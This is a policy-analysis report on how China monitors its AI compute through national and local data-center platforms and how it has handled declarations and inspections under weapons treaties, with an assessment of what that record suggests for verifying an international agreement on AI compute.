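CAICT considers centers with hundreds of PFLOPS large enough to run AI models, fine-tune them (train them further for a particular purpose), and train models with around ten billion parameters. A site with 200 H100s is close to that size. Small sites therefore matter most for an agreement that restricts fine-tuning or the use of dangerous models, and less for one that restricts training frontier models. They could matter more for frontier training if developers learned to combine many of them efficiently.

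Small sites may become more common. MIIT's chief engineer, Zhong Zhihong, described plans for a system with hubs, regional centers and "edge" centers near users, according to 经济参考报. Some of the new centers will still report because large operators run them. China Mobile's branch in Hubei province, for example, has 27 city-level data centers and 42 computing nodes running or under construction, and offers them through a single scheduling platform. Independent small sites are more likely to be overlooked, and partners would have to look for them in local planning records, electricity bills and chip sales.

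### A shrinking remainder or the part that matters?

One view is that the unconnected capacity is a backlog that will shrink each year. Officials still plan to replace the test platform with a full one and to link nearly all public compute by 2028. New data centers also take time to connect, so a country that builds quickly will always have some capacity that is not yet connected.

The platform appears to have fallen further behind construction in 2026, from about four months in March to nearly eight in July. These estimates assume that national capacity grew steadily between the official figures for September and December 2025. On that assumption, it passed the platform's March total of 1,370 EFLOPS in late November and its July total of 1,450 EFLOPS in early December. If the only problem were a fixed delay in connecting new sites, the platform should have stayed about four months behind.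 However, the comparison combines figures from two agencies, and two dates are not enough to establish a trend.

The opposing view is that the unconnected part includes the compute that most needs monitoring under an agreement. Companies that train frontier models on their own chips gain little by listing those chips on a platform, and military users have reasons to stay off it. However, nobody has published a list of the unconnected sites. Many could be ordinary city data centers, and some large in-house clusters may already be connected because they are located in the ten official data center clusters.

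Even near-complete coverage would leave a lot of compute unmonitored. If the platform had monitored 99 percent of national capacity in July, the missing 1 percent would have been 24.5 EFLOPS. That is enough for eight clusters of 10,000 cards, the size CAICT considers necessary for training a large base model. The platform would also still miss chips abroad and any military chips that officials had left out of the national total.

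The first view is reasonable for an information exchange. Partners could accept a declaration that omitted a tenth of China's compute if China disclosed the omission and it shrank over time. The second view is more accurate for a limit on training, because training on a single unseen cluster could be enough to break the agreement. China could reduce that risk fastest by connecting its largest sites first, including those without outside customers, even if this did little to raise the percentage of capacity monitored.

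## What does the network let the Chinese state do at home?

The network helps Chinese officials see who uses compute, but it gives them few new powers over those users. Their stronger powers come from public funding, permits, import approvals and energy law, none of which requires a monitoring platform. The claim that the network is mainly for domestic control is only partly right. Officials clearly want to steer the chip industry and the location of data centers, but there is little sign that they use the platforms to police what companies train.

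### Six powers

| Power | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing which firm rents how much | Written in local rules | Xiamen's reporting format, Shanghai's subsidy forms |
| Steering buyers to domestic chips | In use | Funding conditions, import approvals, electricity subsidies |
| Refusing or moving projects | Refusal in use, moving mostly by encouragement | Project reviews, priority for the hubs |
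| Enforcing energy limits | In use | Inspections under the Energy Conservation Law |
| Giving priority to favored users | Subsidies in use, first call on machines only possible | Compute vouchers, the data administration's platform |
| Cutting off a customer | Only possible | No known rule of the network provides for it |

Shanghai can learn more about a subsidized company than it could from daily reports like Xiamen's. In April 2026, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization (上海市经济和信息化委员会) published forms on which applicants for compute vouchers list every training job. For each job, applicants give the chip model, the number of cards, the size of the AI model, the amount of training data, and the start and end times to the second. Reviewers can pick any entry and ask for the matching log.

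One sample entry describes a model with 9 billion parameters (its internal numbers), trained on 25 billion tokens. The job ran on 56 Nvidia A800 cards for 27.2 days. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the job needed:

6 × (9 × 10^9) × (25 × 10^9) ≈ 1.4 × 10^21 operations

At 312 TFLOPS each, the cards could have done 4.1 × 10^22 operations in that time, so the job accounts for only about 3 percent of their rated capacity. The entry is an illustration, but if a real claim had such a gap, officials could use the data to ask what else the cards had been doing. They would have this data only about companies that want the subsidy.

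Written policy links monitoring to the power to refuse projects. In its 2023 action plan, MIIT called for closer tracking of how full data centers were, and for tougher reviews of new projects in areas where less than half of the rack space was in use. Officials have less power to move projects. Guangdong's five-year computing plan, *广东省算力发展“十五五”规划* (2026), only encourages large data centers to gather in the Shaoguan cluster. There is no known case of officials making a company move a working data center.

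Energy limits are more precise. Regulators set them using power usage effectiveness (PUE), a ratio that energy inspectors use to score sites, where lower is better. A 2021 plan set a target below 1.3, according to Hanso, and MIIT's plan for 2026 to 2030 lowers it to 1.2 for new large sites. Shanghai also uses its list of recommended suppliers as an incentive. Under rules that the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization issued in 2025, a computing provider needs a measured PUE of 1.25 or less and a connection to the city's energy monitoring platform to get on the list.

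To cut off a customer, officials would have to find the data centers that serve it and order them to stop. Reports like Xiamen's would help officials find the data centers because they include each customer's social credit code. But officials would need authority from outside the network to give the order. Under MIIT's construction plan for the interconnection nodes, companies that resell or schedule other suppliers' compute must register to qualify, so a node could presumably turn away a reseller. The plan includes no similar power over customers, who can also rent directly from a cloud company. A company with its own chips would be unaffected if a platform refused to serve it.

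Priority for favored users is similar. No known rule lets a government job on the data administration's platform displace a paying customer's.

### Foreign chips in state-funded data centers

Chinese authorities have told new data centers with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips, according to two unnamed sources in a Reuters report carried by Free Malaysia Today, *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025). Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove any installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Officials would decide case by case on projects further along. The sources did not identify the agencies behind the order, and it was unclear whether it applied nationwide.

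The guidance could apply widely, because most Chinese data centers have received some state funding. Reuters reviewed government tenders and counted more than $100 billion in state funding for AI data center projects since 2021. Another Reuters count found $3.4 billion of state spending in 2024. These figures are hard to reconcile, so they are probably based on different definitions of state funding. An operator would need to know which definition the authorities use.

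One of the sources said the guidance had already halted some projects before construction began, but gave details of only one. A private technology company with state funding had planned to use Nvidia chips at a site in a northwestern province, and that project was on hold.

A year later, Reuters examined more than 150 documents, including procurement notices and contracts, and found Chinese projects worth over 23 billion yuan (more than $3 billion) built around restricted Nvidia chips. Local governments backed some of the ventures, according to AsiaOne's *Huang exit and US scrutiny imperil $3.9b in Chinese AI projects* (2026). One site in Gansu was due to have thousands of Nvidia chips installed before the end of the year, though it is unclear whether they arrived. The 23 billion yuan includes buildings and power systems, and some of the projects are only plans.

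Other state institutions kept acquiring Nvidia products. The national supercomputing center in Jinan was still getting them in November 2026, according to Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026). A university with close military ties bought H200 chips in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026).

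These cases make a strictly enforced nationwide ban unlikely, but they do not prove that anyone broke the Chinese guidance. The guidance was for new data centers, officials may have allowed exceptions, and the American blacklist is a separate matter. Nvidia still had 34 percent of Chinese AI chip shipments in the first half of 2026, according to an IDC estimate that AsiaOne cites, although many of the buyers were probably private companies outside the guidance.

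Beijing earlier demanded that data centers buy more than half of their chips from Chinese makers, according to PC Gamer's *China has reportedly told its data center operators to source more than 50 percent of their chips from domestic manufacturers*. By June 2026, the NDRC was drafting a 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) plan for a national network of AI data centers, with at least 80 percent of the core technology from local suppliers. China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the network, according to Constantin (2026), *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia*. If the government adopts that draft, the state could choose chips as an owner and would have less need to pressure private buyers. Guangdong's plan, published in November 2026, only "encourages" computing centers to put domestic chips first.

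Short supply limits how hard officials can push companies to use domestic chips. In August 2026 an executive at a Chinese power engineering company told the state broadcaster CCTV that domestic chips were oversubscribed and buyers might wait a year, 第一财经 reported. Private demand for Nvidia's products also remains strong. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance ordered more than 3 million units of a new Nvidia graphics card, worth over $35 billion at list price, according to *China Firms Order $35 Billion in Nvidia Chips, Reuters Says* (2026). Nvidia told customers it might not be able to fill the orders.

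Officials have more control over H200 purchases than guidance alone would give them. Companies that want to import the chip must tell officials how many they need and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Officials therefore have this information before the chips arrive, without needing the network. Total imports may stay below 200,000 chips. Because the H200 has the same rated speed as the H100, that would be at most 9 percent of the national capacity reported for June 2026.

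No public evidence shows that officials have used platform data to find foreign chips. They may not have needed to, because the 2025 national survey included a question about companies' share of domestic chips several months before the guidance became known.

### Do the official aims explain the design?

The government gives four main reasons for the network: to keep machines busier, to make compute cheaper for small firms, to balance computing with electricity supply, and to make the system more resilient.

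The best-supported domestic use of the network is reducing wasted computing capacity. In 2021, before the AI boom, planners set a target of 60 percent rack use, and MIIT's latest five-year plan presents automated monitoring as a way to raise the use of computing resources. Xiamen's hourly readings and Shanghai's ratio of used to rented card-days would both help officials find waste.

Cheaper access to compute is also a plausible motive. Guangdong plans a provincial platform where companies can trade compute, connected to the national platform and to city ones. One stated aim is to lower costs for small firms and research institutes. The marketplaces and vouchers are consistent with this motive, though small firms get only a little of the country's compute through them.

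Power balancing has influenced the choice of sites more than the design of the monitoring. Guangdong wants to adjust computing loads together with the electricity grid, which would require up-to-date power readings. Xiamen's format has no field for them, and Shanghai monitors data centers' energy efficiency on a separate platform. Resilience has had even less visible influence, though Guangdong wants Shaoguan to serve as a strategic backup for the computing load of the province's big cities.

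Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo's Standing Committee, covered all four aims on a tour of computing sites in May 2026. In Xinhua's *Chinese vice-premier calls for accelerating national integrated computing network* (2026), he links stronger monitoring and scheduling to easier access and a better match between supply and demand. He also calls for stronger security for infrastructure, models, data and networks, and for domestic hardware that is "highly effective" rather than just "usable". He does not ask for monitoring of what users train, though he treats the security of models and machines as one problem.

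A system built mainly to police AI developers would probably cover companies' own clusters first, have a code for training jobs and set penalties for staying off the platform. The public rules do none of this. However, one detail, Xiamen's split of each customer's capacity into Chinese and Nvidia chips, does point to control. The split is of little use for scheduling, since the daily report already gives the brand of every card.

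### The filing of generative models

China also regulates AI services, apparently through a system separate from the computing network. Companies must file a generative model if they offer it to the public in a service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people. The cyberspace authorities run the process, according to *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide on the website of Guangzhou's industry bureau. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model, then passes the case to the national office for a second review.

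The filing documents cover the model's functions, its training data, content moderation, blocked keywords and a safety assessment. Compute is not listed, although the list is open-ended. Applicants under Shanghai's voucher notice give the size of each model and the hours of training, but the notice does not require them to have filed the model.

The two systems may be closer than the guide suggests. Peking University's register of its own AI projects, *校内大模型项目登记表* (2026), has fields for the number and maker of the training cards, the owner of any outside cloud, the province where that cloud's machines are, and whether the underlying model has been through the national filing. The university may have borrowed some of these fields from the official form, but the register is an internal document and doesn't establish what the state collects.

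Connecting the systems would be technically easy. Officials could use company names or social credit codes to match a filed model with the company's rented capacity, and then look for heavy users that had filed nothing. There is no public evidence that they do this. The results would be ambiguous, because companies don't have to file models that they use only internally or never release. A treaty partner relying on the filing records would have the same problem, because the records would leave out unreleased models.

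### Does control at home help or hinder a declaration?

China can declare only the compute its government knows about, and controlling compute at home gives officials reasons to collect that information. To apply the 30 percent rule, they had to learn how far along each project was and whose chips it contained. Import approvals and subsidy claims add details that no general survey is known to have collected. The government can also press companies to report, since a company that refuses may lose a subsidy or a permit.

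Records that the state also uses at home may be more reliable. If planners, grid companies and subsidy offices all depend on a data center's figures, one of them is likely to notice a large error. A government that wanted to deceive its treaty partners would have to falsify several sets of working records or keep a second set for foreigners. This protection is weaker for a single secret site, which the government could leave out of all the records.

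A limit on training would require even more control. China would have to stop any company that broke the limit, so its partners would expect it to be able to cut off a user, which is the least documented of the six powers. It would also need a way to stop companies that own their chips.

But the same uses give people reasons to hide or distort the data. Under the guidance on foreign chips, a state-funded center has a motive to label Nvidia cards as Chinese and to exaggerate how much it has built, because projects more than 30 percent complete are decided case by case. A private company may stay off a voluntary platform if it expects questions about its chip suppliers. Beijing also has its own reasons for secrecy, apart from any legal restrictions. Ding called computing power an important indicator of national strength, and a list of chips by maker would show Washington where China still depends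 on American products.

The case for control is therefore stronger for some parts of a declaration than for others. Officials need to know the locations, power use and total capacity of data centers to plan the electricity supply, and most operators lose little by reporting them. Chip models are harder to get because they reveal where the chips came from, but a limit on chips would require them. China could get better answers by promising companies that it would not use the register to enforce its chip policy. It would then have to enforce that policy through import approvals and funding conditions, as it mostly seems to do already.

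## How has China handled declarations and inspections under weapons treaties?

China files most of the declarations that weapons treaties require, and by its own account it has received more chemical weapons inspections than any other country. It is much less open about nuclear matters. Foreign inspectors see only a few of its civilian nuclear facilities, and it does not publish the number of its warheads. The biological weapons treaty has no inspections, so other governments cannot easily check China's annual reports.

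| Field | What China declares | Who inspects | Main disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | Industrial sites, former weapons plants, defensive research | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Research on drugs and toxins with possible military uses |
| Nuclear | Civilian facilities that China has offered for inspection | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Warhead numbers, an alleged test, missing plutonium reports |
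| Biological | Laboratories, vaccine plants, defensive research, disease outbreaks | Nobody | An alleged past weapons program, toxin research |

### Chemical declarations and inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and had 193 members by July 2025, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. It bans chemical weapons and requires members to destroy any they have. It also covers much civilian industry, because factories that make pesticides, dyes or plastics handle chemicals that could be used in weapons.

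The convention sorts these chemicals into three lists. Schedule 1 contains warfare agents such as sarin and their immediate precursors. Schedule 2 contains dangerous chemicals with some commercial uses, and Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene. Members also have to declare many plants that make other organic chemicals, since some of them could switch to making weapons.

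Members report what their sites did in the past year and, for the three schedules, what they expect them to do in the next. OPCW's April note, *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026), covers both kinds of report. OPCW inspectors can then compare a site's plans with what it later says it did. They also visit some of the declared sites each year. Any member can request a "challenge inspection" of a site it suspects, declared or not, but none has ever done so.

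China claims to have more declared industrial sites than any other member of the Chemical Weapons Convention. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office, reports 701 inspections by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites. The table adds earlier totals from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and from an official report on 2016, *中国履行《禁止化学武器公约》报告(2016)*.

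| Date | Total inspections | Average per year since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| June 2011 | 260 | |
| December 2016 | 467 | 38 |
| December 2024 | 701 | 29 |

China received 28 industrial inspections in 2016 but averaged 15 a year from 2018 through 2022, or 75 in total, according to its paper for the treaty's 2023 review conference (OPCW, 2023). The pandemic probably explains most of the slowdown.

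In 2016, the OPCW carried out eight inspections in China at sites with Schedule 2 chemicals, seven at sites with Schedule 3 chemicals and 13 at plants making other organic chemicals. Inspectors took samples for analysis at only one of the Schedule 2 sites. Another 11 inspections that year concerned chemical weapons that Japan abandoned in China during World War II.

The white paper does not give the number of declared sites, so it is hard to tell from the inspection totals what share of them has been inspected. If China had 1,000 declared sites and received 28 industrial inspections a year, the average site would be inspected about once every 36 years. Inspectors choose riskier sites more often, but most of what they know about the others comes from the Chinese government.

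### The National Authority

Every member of the Chemical Weapons Convention must set up a National Authority, an office that collects information at home and deals with the OPCW. In China, a council of ministries decides policy and coordinates inspections. An office in MIIT, the ministry that also runs the China Computing Power Platform, handles the daily work. Provincial governments have their own offices, as do some cities and counties with large chemical industries.

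A plant in Jiangsu that makes a Schedule 2 chemical would probably report its output to a local or provincial office, which would check the figures and pass them to MIIT. The ministry would combine them with figures from other provinces into a national declaration. If the OPCW chose the plant for an inspection, the same offices would prepare the managers and accompany the inspectors. Hong Kong and Macao have separate laws and collect their own data, but they also declare through Beijing.

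This arrangement has a firmer legal basis than the registration of data centers, which relies on notices from regulators. China issued its regulations on controlled chemicals in 1995, two years before the convention took effect, and has since amended them. They cover production, trade, use, storage, imports and exports.

The council of ministries also ensures that the OPCW receives one Chinese declaration, whichever ministry the data came from. For compute, no known body is responsible for reconciling the National Data Administration's figures with MIIT's for foreign recipients.

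### Former weapons plants and Japan's abandoned weapons

China has admitted that it once had chemical weapons facilities. It declared to the OPCW that it had destroyed all of them before ratifying the convention in April 1997, according to *China, a firm supporter of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, an opinion piece from the state media outlet CGTN. OPCW inspectors therefore could not have watched the destruction. They could visit what remained of the sites and examine records, but confirming that a state destroyed everything is harder than watching it destroy what it has declared.

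China also declares some military research. Two facilities of its Chemical Defense Institute, a military research body, made small quantities of Schedule 1 chemicals in 2014. China reported on this production in 2015 and later declared the facilities' plans for 2016. The convention allows such production for protective purposes, such as testing gas masks, but tightly limits the quantity.

China itself demands a fuller declaration from Japan of the weapons that Japan left behind. Japan has to pay for their destruction and provide the experts and equipment. The white paper says that the work has missed four deadlines and that Japan has not given comprehensive, detailed and accurate information on where the weapons are. It also says the weapons have poisoned more than 2,000 people since the war. At least 107 of the 193 inspections that were not at civilian industrial sites concerned these weapons,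 so a sizable part of China's inspection record comes from checks on Japan's obligations.

The United States has more doubts about China's chemical research than about its chemical industry. In November 2024 it told the OPCW's annual conference that it was concerned about China's interest in toxins and "pharmaceutical-based agents", according to the U.S. State Department's annual report on arms control compliance (2025). Pharmaceutical-based agents are drugs, such as powerful sedatives, that an army or police force could use to incapacitate people. Routine inspections of chemical factories would probably not settle this concern, because a laboratory can study such drugs in small amounts for medical reasons.

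### Nuclear safeguards

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons must accept International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards on all their nuclear material. Safeguards are the accounts, seals, cameras and inspections the agency uses to check that the material stays in peaceful use. The treaty exempts five nuclear powers: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. All five have voluntarily opened some civilian facilities to the agency, partly to answer complaints that the treaty is unfair.

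China signed its voluntary safeguards agreement with the IAEA in 1988. By April 2026 it had offered 30 facilities for safeguards, including power reactors, research reactors, a uranium enrichment plant and a fuel production line, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Implementation of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2026). China decides which facilities to list, and the IAEA selects which of those to safeguard. The table shows where the agency applied safeguards in 2024, based on an annual nuclear survey by Hiroshima Prefecture (2026).

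| State | Facilities under safeguards in 2024 | Does its Additional Protocol allow extra visits? |
|---|---|---|
| China | One power reactor, one enrichment plant | No |
| France | One fuel plant, one reprocessing plant, one enrichment plant | To a limited extent |
| Russia | One storage site | No |
| United Kingdom | One enrichment plant, two storage sites | To a limited extent |
| United States | One storage site | Yes |

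With two facilities, China is not unusually closed by this measure, since the American and Russian numbers are even lower. The numbers depend heavily on which facilities the IAEA chooses to inspect. In France, 17 facilities were open to regular inspections, but the agency chose three. It has little reason to spend much of its budget checking whether a state is using a civilian reactor to get nuclear weapons if the state already has them.

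The last column shows a clearer difference. An Additional Protocol is an agreement that gives the IAEA more information and, in most countries, the right to visit places beyond the usual inspection points. These visits, called complementary access, help the agency look for undeclared activities. China was the first of the five nuclear powers to bring an Additional Protocol into force, in March 2002, but its version, like Russia's, leaves out complementary access.

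Safeguards in China therefore check whether a few entries on China's list of facilities are correct, but not whether the list is complete. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that nuclear material at selected facilities in the five nuclear-weapon states had either stayed in peaceful use or been withdrawn as their agreements allow. For 75 other countries, it concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. China's agreement was never meant to support that broader conclusion, because the country has a legal nuclear weapons program outside the safeguards.

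### The missing plutonium reports

Plutonium forms in reactor fuel and can be used in reactors or bombs. In the late 1990s, China and a small group of other countries agreed to publish each year how much separated civilian plutonium they hold. China reported 13.8 kilograms for the end of 2010, the first time it had any to declare, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Countries*. It reported 40.9 kilograms for the end of 2016 in a September 2017 note to the IAEA, which the agency published as *Communication Received from China Concerning its Policies Regarding the Management of Plutonium* (2017).

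China has stopped reporting its civilian plutonium to the IAEA. As of March 2, 2026, it had not submitted figures for any year from 2017 to 2024, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026). Russia still reports, even though its relations with the West have collapsed, and declared 66.1 tonnes for 2024. The United Kingdom declared 140.9 tonnes, including plutonium it stores for other countries.

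The guidelines are voluntary, so Beijing broke no treaty when it stopped reporting. The quantities in its old reports were tiny, but China has since been building reactors and reprocessing plants that could separate much more plutonium. As the program grew, the reports would have become more useful to outsiders and perhaps more sensitive. They never covered the military stock, which the panel estimates at 2.9 tonnes, about 70 times the last civilian figure.

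### Test-monitoring stations and an alleged test

China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 but, like the United States, has not ratified it. The treaty is not in force, but an international network of stations already monitors for explosions and samples the air for radioactive particles. China agreed to host 11 stations and a laboratory. By April 2026 it had built all but one, a station in Beijing to detect very low-frequency sound, and was still choosing a site for it.

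After a station is built, the treaty organization has to certify that it works and sends data properly. Six of China's 11 stations had been certified by April 2026, the first in December 2016, 20 years after China signed the treaty. Two more began certification in October 2025. The foreign ministry points out that China has been the second-largest contributor to the treaty organization's budget since 2020. China's slow start therefore does not mean that it refuses to cooperate, though it left other countries with less data from Chinese territory for many years.

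American officials have accused China of using those gaps. In its 2020 compliance report, the State Department claimed Beijing was hiding data on its nuclear tests by blocking sensors in the monitoring network, according to The Washington Times (2020). In the 2025 edition, the department listed no new problems with China's testing moratorium but again cited a lack of transparency as a concern.

In February 2026, US arms control official Thomas DiNanno made the accusation much more specific, claiming that China had conducted a nuclear test on June 22, 2020, and had muffled the seismic signal by "decoupling", which usually means setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity. The Tribune's *China shuns any nuclear commitments for itself* notes that DiNanno gave no further evidence and that the annual compliance reports had never listed the event. Associated Press' *US sheds light on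 its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reports that another official, Christopher Yeaw, then presented what he called declassified details in Geneva.

China says it has always kept its testing moratorium. Earlier American reports did not mention the alleged test, but this is only weak reason to doubt the allegation, since the public editions leave out classified information. The dispute would be easier to settle if the treaty were in force, because members could then request an on-site inspection. Neither China nor the United States has ratified it.

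### Warheads and limits

China does not publish the number of nuclear warheads it has. NTI, an American nonprofit, estimates that it has about 600, of which about 24 are deployed. The Chinese government says it keeps its forces at the minimum level that national security requires, but it gives no number for that minimum. *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* (Liang, 2026) reports that US intelligence alleges China has put intercontinental missiles in a third of the silos at its new missile bases.

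In the white paper, China defends this secrecy by arguing that transparency about "intentions and policies" matters most, and cites its promise never to use nuclear weapons first as the best example. The foreign ministry adds in its 2026 NPT report that disclosure should be voluntary and that the wrong kind could harm stability. The military argument is that a state with a smaller arsenal is safer if its enemy does not know exactly how many weapons it has or where they are. Other governments reply that they cannot verify an intention, and that intentions can change faster than arsenals. Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, thinks the white paper may disappoint readers who wanted more detail about the arsenal, but that such detail was never likely.

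China also refuses to negotiate nuclear limits with the United States and Russia. New START, the last treaty limiting those two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, lapsed in February 2026, and the United States demanded that any successor include China, according to AFP's *US says China 'massively expanded' nuclear arsenal* (2026). In April, China's foreign ministry called three-way talks unfair, unreasonable and unrealistic at this stage because China's force is "nowhere near" the size of the other two. China wants the largest powers to make deep cuts first.

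Beijing still talks to Washington about nuclear weapons. American diplomats planned to meet a Chinese delegation in Geneva in February 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *US Nuclear Delegation to Meet Chinese Counterparts in Geneva*, 2026). But the wider conditions for an agreement are poor. The NPT review conference failed later that year (Flatoff, Liang and Clarke, *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle*, 2026).

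### Biological reports without inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development and possession of biological weapons, but it has no inspectorate and requires no regular declarations. Since 1987 its members have been politically committed to exchanging information each year on standard forms, known as confidence-building measures, but nobody routinely visits the laboratories they report. The UN Secretary-General can have experts investigate an alleged use of biological weapons, and China has nominated experts and laboratories for these investigations.

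China joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984 and has filed a report every year since 1989, according to the US State Department and *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2026) by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The reports cover disease outbreaks, high-security laboratories, biodefense research, scientific publications, vaccine plants and relevant laws. Many members file less regularly. Just over 110 of the 186 filed in 2024, and Iran has filed only twice since 2011.

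Other treaty members receive China's reports, but each state decides whether to publish its own reports. China's foreign ministry lists the subjects its reports cover but does not provide the reports or say whether they are public. Outside researchers therefore depend partly on what governments choose to reveal about the reports.

The State Department says China's yearly reports are incomplete. It believes China had an offensive program from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s and made weapons from ricin, botulinum toxin and the agents of anthrax, plague and other diseases. It identifies two production facilities, one in Beijing and one in Lingbao. China has never listed these facilities or admitted to such a program in its reports, although members of the convention have agreed to report past offensive work. If the program lasted into the late 1980s, it continued for several years after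 China joined the convention.

The second complaint is about current research. The State Department says that Chinese military medical institutes study toxins that could have uses in weapons, and that China's reports omit its work on toxins from marine animals. The department has declared Russia and North Korea in violation, but for China it raises only a concern about compliance. Toxin research can also lead to vaccines, antidotes and painkillers, and the department's public report contains too little evidence for outsiders to judge the purpose of China's research.

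China rejects the charges in general terms, saying in the white paper that it "always fully and rigorously" meets its obligations under the convention. But Beijing has been reluctant to discuss the details with Washington, and by April 2022 it had refused to meet on the subject two years in a row, according to The Washington Times (2022).

China supports inspections in principle. In the 1990s, governments began negotiating a protocol that would have added mandatory declarations and visits to the Biological Weapons Convention. The talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft, and the Chinese foreign ministry says it regretted the failure. In a paper submitted during new talks from 2023 to 2025, China called a verification mechanism the most effective way to ensure compliance and build trust. It wants members to resume negotiating a legally binding protocol.

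This support has required little of China so far, because no protocol has come close to adoption since 2001. The foreign ministry's account also gives no details of what inspectors could see at military laboratories. Even so, China has said on record that confidence-building reports are not enough and that a treaty needs verification. American negotiators could quote that position in talks on compute.

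### Is China more open about industry than about its armed forces?

The simplest explanation for this record is that China accepts outside checks that apply to every country and concern industry, but resists those that involve its military. This fits the hundreds of visits to its chemical plants, its secrecy about warheads, and its preference for UN bodies over talks with Washington.

China has, however, disclosed some military information. It declared the work its military Chemical Defense Institute does with Schedule 1 chemicals. It notified the United States and Russia before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024, and it has a standing agreement with Russia on such notices. It has also sent the UN yearly figures on its military spending since 2007 and reports to the UN's register of conventional arms.

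These disclosures are easier to make than they may seem because they reveal some of China's military activity without showing how many of its most important weapons it has. The chemical institute makes small quantities of chemicals for a purpose the treaty allows. A missile launch notice prevents a dangerous misunderstanding and reveals a launch that other countries would detect anyway. A total for military spending reveals little about particular weapons.

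The plutonium reports are the strongest civilian counterexample, because China stopped filing them even though they covered an industrial material under guidelines that several countries shared. One could argue that plutonium is never purely civilian, because the material in a reactor program could also supply warheads. But large AI clusters also have military uses, so that argument would make the rule about industry less useful for compute.

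Legal force probably matters as well. The chemical convention makes declarations compulsory, and another member can raise a missing one with the OPCW. The plutonium guidelines were voluntary, so China could stop reporting with few consequences. China's biological reports are not legally binding either, yet it has filed them for more than 35 years. A state may keep filing a voluntary report if nobody can check it and the sensitive parts are easy to leave out.

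Other nuclear powers behave similarly in some respects. Russia has not accepted complementary access under its Additional Protocol, and its biological reports have never mentioned defense ministry sites, according to the State Department. Britain and France have not joined the limits that the United States and Russia negotiated. The United States rejected the biological protocol that China says it wanted.

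Under New START and earlier treaties, the United States and Russia, the two largest nuclear powers, inspected each other's missile bases and exchanged data on their weapons. They agreed to this because both had large arsenals and each wanted to see the other's. China has never let a rival count its main weapons in this way. Its record on chemical weapons is evidence of administrative competence, but it does not show that Beijing would accept intrusive inspections of something it considers central to its national strength.

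### Which precedent is closest to compute?

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest match for AI compute. Both chemicals and AI chips have many ordinary uses, and private companies own most of the sites. A size threshold can exempt small sites, and the state can collect declarations through provincial offices. MIIT already does this for chemicals, so China would not need to give the job to a new ministry.

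The analogy fails when inspectors need to know what a site has been doing. A sample from a chemical plant can contain traces of what the plant made earlier, but an AI chip keeps no trace of last month's training run, so inspectors would need records, devices or repeated calculations. Declarations would also need updating more often, because compute is growing so quickly that an annual one could be badly out of date within months.

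A political agreement to inspect AI compute is also harder to reach than one to inspect for chemical weapons. Nearly every country has given up chemical weapons, and China says it destroyed its own facilities before ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention, so inspections help it confirm that other countries don't have these weapons either. No government has given up advanced AI, and China plans to keep expanding its compute.

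Nuclear safeguards offer a better model for counting. Inspectors account for plutonium by weight and could account for chips by model and serial number. They could also track both from the few factories that make them. However, instruments can detect radiation from nuclear material, while an undeclared AI cluster mostly gives off heat, like any other data center. The exemption for nuclear powers is an even bigger obstacle to copying this model, because a compute agreement would be nearly useless if it exempted the countries with the most compute and let each of them choose which data centers to show.

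The dispute over warheads may be the best guide to how China would negotiate a limit on AI compute. Beijing refuses nuclear talks partly because its arsenal is smaller, and it could use the same argument if it had less compute than the United States. It might demand American cuts first, or a limit high enough for China to catch up. But it could also see a limit as a chance to restrain the United States, which would give it a reason to accept inspections it has refused for warheads.

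The Biological Weapons Convention is the closest precedent for an AI compute agreement under which governments only exchange information. Governments would fill in standard forms each year, nobody would inspect the sites, and partners would argue over what the forms left out. Intent would be similarly hard to judge, since a toxin study may be for medicine or weapons and a training run may be for a chatbot or a cyberweapon. But a few scientists can do dangerous biological work in one room, while training a frontier model takes a large data center, so partners would have a better chance of finding an undeclared data center than an undeclared laboratory.

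An exchange of compute data could end as the plutonium reports did. China could share totals while its capacity was modest and stop when the numbers became more revealing, without breaking any obligation. Under a binding agreement with a fixed reporting date, China could still stop, but a missed declaration would be a violation that partners could respond to.

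## Is Chinese compute more transparent than American compute?

The answer depends on who is looking. Chinese officials have a national register of data centers, while American officials do not. But a journalist or foreign analyst can usually learn much more about a large data center in Texas than about one in Inner Mongolia. The table covers three audiences separately.

| Audience | Chinese compute | American compute |
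|---|---|---|
| The country's own government | A register of sites above 100 standard racks, a 2025 survey with chip counts, automated readings from part of the total | No register of AI chips or clusters, an energy survey proposed for 2027, a list of very large power users on one regional grid |
| The rival government | Satellite images, chip sales, customs records, intelligence | Satellite images, local permits, company accounts, intelligence |
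| The public | An official national total, city totals, a few named sites | No official total, but permits, company accounts and independent estimates for many of the largest sites |

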